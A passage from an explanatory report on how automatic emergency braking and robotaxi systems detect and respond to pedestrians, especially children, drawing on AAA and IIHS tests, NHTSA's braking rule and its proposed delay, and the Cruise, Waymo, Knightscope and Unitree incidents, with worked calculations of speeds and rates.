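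Kidd and Spivey also warn that testing organisations' use of standard mannequins, designed to look like a person to a car's sensors, may encourage manufacturers to design systems that recognise the mannequins better than they recognise people. The Honda's results support this warning, because it had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's ordinary night test, where the mannequins wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Subaru's results show that production hardware can cope with all four outfits.

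### Have newer cars improved?

Cars have become better at responding to pedestrians at night, but unevenly. AAA tested four cars at night, with low beams and no street lighting, as an adult mannequin moved across their path at 5 km/h. The cars were newer versions of four models that AAA had tested in 2019, when none responded to the mannequin at night.

| Car | Collisions avoided in 2019 | Collisions avoided in 2025 |
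|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

The Accord cut its speed by about 51% on average, but two of its five runs ended in a collision at full speed. The averages in the IIHS table may hide similar differences between runs.

The Tesla issued a warning about 25 metres from the mannequin but didn't brake until it was about 3 metres away. By then it had slowed to roughly 31 km/h, probably because the test driver lifted off the accelerator after the warning, as AAA's procedure required. The result might have been worse if the driver had ignored the warning.

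AAA then dressed the mannequin in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that American road workers wear. By day, the clothing did not make the cars worse at avoiding the mannequin. At night, the effect ranged from better avoidance to no detection. The Camry still avoided every collision, while the Accord gave no warning and hit the mannequin at full speed in all five runs.

The Accord had responded in three of five runs with ordinary clothing. If clothing made no difference, there would still be a one-in-twelve chance that all three responses came in those runs, so this result is weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing alongside the IIHS tests, in which another Honda did not respond when the clothing was reflective.

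Neither study used a child mannequin. The standard IIHS test includes one, but it wears the same black shirt and blue trousers as the adult mannequin. A useful next test would repeat the IIHS lighting and clothing conditions with a child mannequin, since the detectors in Li and colleagues' study missed children most often at night.

### The US braking rule

In May 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA issued a rule requiring automatic braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that the systems must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at up to 45 mph. A car needs more than three times the distance to brake from 45 mph as from 25 mph, the speed in the IIHS and AAA tests, so it has to recognise a pedestrian from much farther away.

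The rule also includes a test in which a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction. NHTSA corrected an error in that test in November 2024 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024).

The rule has not yet taken full effect. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. NHTSA's administrator said "the technology has not progressed as much as expected", according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*.

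Car makers sued to block the rule in January 2025, and the case was still pending when NHTSA proposed the delay. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters story, reports that the car makers' trade group argues the standard would make cars brake erratically. This is the trade-off between misses and false alarms described at the start of the report.

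If the rule works as NHTSA expects, the delay would lead to more deaths and injuries. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, counting collisions between vehicles as well as collisions with pedestrians.

### Cruise and children

In November 2023, the American news site The Intercept reported on internal documents from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The documents included concerns that Cruise's cars might drive too fast near children, and that the company had too little data about situations involving children. One assessment, based on simulation, read, "we can't rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child", according to Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*.

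The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* reports that, in a test drive described in the documents, the car's software recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car still struck it with a mirror at 28 mph. The mirror strike suggests that the car was trying to pass the dummy and left too little room, so a better detector might not have prevented the collision.

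Cruise said The Intercept was "misrepresenting" its practices. It acknowledged problems with tracking children at the roadside in simulations but said it had resolved them. A spokesperson put the risk of a potential collision with a child at one per 300 million miles of fleet driving, and said that Cruise had since improved on this figure and that its cars had never hit a child on the road.

That record can't confirm the estimate. By the reasoning in the previous section, a fleet would have to drive about 900 million miles without hitting a child to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one in 300 million. If the true rate were ten times higher, at one collision per 30 million miles, a fleet that had driven 5 million miles would still have an 85% chance of having hit no children.

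NHTSA was already investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. Three weeks after the article, it sent Cruise *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023) to get more information about how the cars behaved near pedestrians.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, uses video from the car and from a school security camera. The morning was clear and dry. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and driven north with nobody inside.

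Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front, and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, but hit her near its right headlight, which means she had already crossed most of its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds.

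In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the 17 mph speed and the braking, but doesn't give the impact speed or when the car detected her.

If Waymo is right, a better detector would have made little difference, because no camera or lidar on the car could have seen the girl any earlier. The car could still have allowed for a child hidden from view. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given these conditions and whether it kept to posted speed limits.

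### Would a human driver have hit her harder?

Waymo says its peer-reviewed model shows that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

The comparison is plausible if both drivers start at 17 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², the rate used in earlier examples, the robotaxi would need 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A person who braked just as hard but 0.3 seconds later would hit the girl at 14 mph, and a computer could plausibly react that much sooner than a person.

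But a careful driver might have been going more slowly. When two cars brake equally hard over the same distance, the square of their speed falls by the same amount. For the robotaxi, that amount was:

17² − 6² = 253

The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car going slower than 15.9 mph that started braking at the same point would have stopped before reaching her. The robotaxi would have stopped in time if it had been going 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left.

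The table adds an assumption that the robotaxi took half a second to respond, as in the kerb example. If so, it was 7.4 metres from the girl when she came into view.

| Driver | Speed | Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 17 mph | 0.5 seconds | 7.9 m | Hits her at 6 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 0.8 seconds | 10.2 m | Hits her at 14 mph |
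| Robotaxi | 15 mph | 0.5 seconds | 6.6 m | Stops 0.8 m short |
| Attentive human | 12 mph | 0.8 seconds | 6.3 m | Stops 1.1 m short |

Waymo's figure is therefore good evidence that its car reacted quickly, but not that it chose a safe speed. This calculation doesn't show that most people would have slowed to 12 mph. Some would have driven at the 25 mph limit, or looked at their phones. Investigators could settle the question by measuring how fast people drive past that queue at drop-off time.

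The NTSB was still investigating when it published its preliminary account in March 2026. NHTSA had opened its own investigation in January, and a Reuters story that mentioned it in November reported no outcome.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In a letter quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the Austin district wrote that one car passed a bus "while the student was still in the road".

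Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. These cars had evidently detected the bus. They may have misread its signals, or read them correctly and set off anyway.

On 12 January 2026, after the recall, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which reports the NTSB's preliminary findings, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Asking for help was the right step, but the car had no protection against the assistant's mistake.

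On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the software fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The post also notes that the total number of incidents is hidden in the public filing.

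Without that number, it's hard to tell whether the fix helped. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before the fix and 30 in the nine months after. Most would have happened after the fix, even though the monthly rate had halved. But any incident after the fix shows that it did not eliminate the problem. The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents.

### A security robot and a humanoid

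Slower robots have also hurt children. On 7 July 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The robot is five feet tall and weighs 300 pounds (136 kg). The boy had a scraped leg and a swollen foot.

*K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) gives two accounts of the collision. The boy's mother said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and kept moving. The robot reportedly ran over his foot. Knightscope said the robot veered left to avoid the boy, who then ran backwards into it, and that it stopped until his guardians had collected him.

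If Knightscope is right, the robot detected the boy but didn't avoid him. If his mother is right, it may have lost track of him once he was on the ground, where some sensors have trouble detecting objects. Records of the robot's sensor readings and wheel movements could show which account is correct, but Knightscope gave only a summary in its statement.

Knightscope said that the robot's sensors registered no vibration alert and that its motors did not fault, as they would have if it had hit an obstacle. It is worrying that the systems that should detect an impact apparently missed a collision with a toddler, because the robot then had to rely on seeing him.

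Knightscope also said its robots had driven over 25,000 miles, typically at about 1 mph, with no earlier reported incidents. The parents said a security guard had told them the robot had hurt another child a few days before.

A video that spread in June 2026 showed a humanoid robot kicking a child in the stomach at a public demonstration in Xinjiang, China. The robot was a Unitree G1, and the child was not seriously injured, according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). Engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". The video can't show what the robot's software detected, so the incident isn't evidence that the robot misclassified the child, though it does show why audiences should stay out of reach of a robot that kicks.

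### Sorting the cases by failure

The first section described three ways to fail a pedestrian: not detecting the person, assigning the wrong class, and detecting the person correctly but responding badly. The cases sort roughly as follows:

| Case | Most likely failure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Honda and Mazda with reflective strips | Missed or wrong class | The cars did not slow at all |
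| Accord with high-visibility clothing | Missed or wrong class | No warning in any run |
| Tesla's one collision at night | Bad response | It warned at 25 m but braked at under 4 m |
| Cruise and the child-sized dummy | Bad response | Internal documents say the car recognised it |
| Waymo in Santa Monica | Bad response, if it should have slowed earlier | Waymo says it detected the girl at once |
| Waymo and school buses | Wrong reading of the signals, or bad response | The cars stopped, then set off again |
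| Knightscope | Disputed | The two accounts conflict |
| Humanoid kick | Unknown | A video can't show what the software detected |

A track test can't show whether a car failed to detect a mannequin or misclassified it, because the researchers see only what the car does. If the radar detected the mannequin but the software labelled it a road sign, the result would look the same as if the car hadn't detected it at all. Uber's crash in Tempe, which involved both a wrong label and a bad response, is unusual because investigators published what the software had recorded.

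None of these cases clearly involves a self-driving car that failed to detect a child. Such failures may not be rare, since most end without a collision and nobody reports them. Self-driving cars have more sensors than most of the cars in the track tests, so they may miss fewer people.

### How often do robotaxis injure pedestrians?

Waymo said in late 2025 that its cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes" involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. That would be a reduction of about 92%, a large difference even if the comparison were somewhat unfair. But the figure is Waymo's own, and neither crash rate can be worked out from the ratio alone. The comparison's accuracy depends on whether the human drivers used similar streets and how many minor injuries they failed to report.

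Deaths are easier to count but too rare to show whether a self-driving fleet is safer than human drivers. AAA estimates that there were 7,318 pedestrian deaths in the US in 2023. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so there is roughly one pedestrian death per 440 million miles. A fleet that had driven 200 million miles would be expected to cause fewer than one, even if it were as dangerous as human drivers.

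There is even less data about children. The Santa Monica collision was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Over roughly 200 million miles of driving, that is one contact per 100 million miles. With only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 28 million miles to one per 830 million. Comparing this with human drivers would also be unfair to Waymo, which has to report minor collisions that a human driver might never report.

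Waymo's overall figure doesn't show how much robotaxis reduce injuries to children. Suppose that human drivers injured 120 pedestrians over some distance, 12 of them children, and that robotaxis injured 10 pedestrians over the same distance, 6 of them children. Robotaxis would have injured one-twelfth as many pedestrians as human drivers did, but half as many children.
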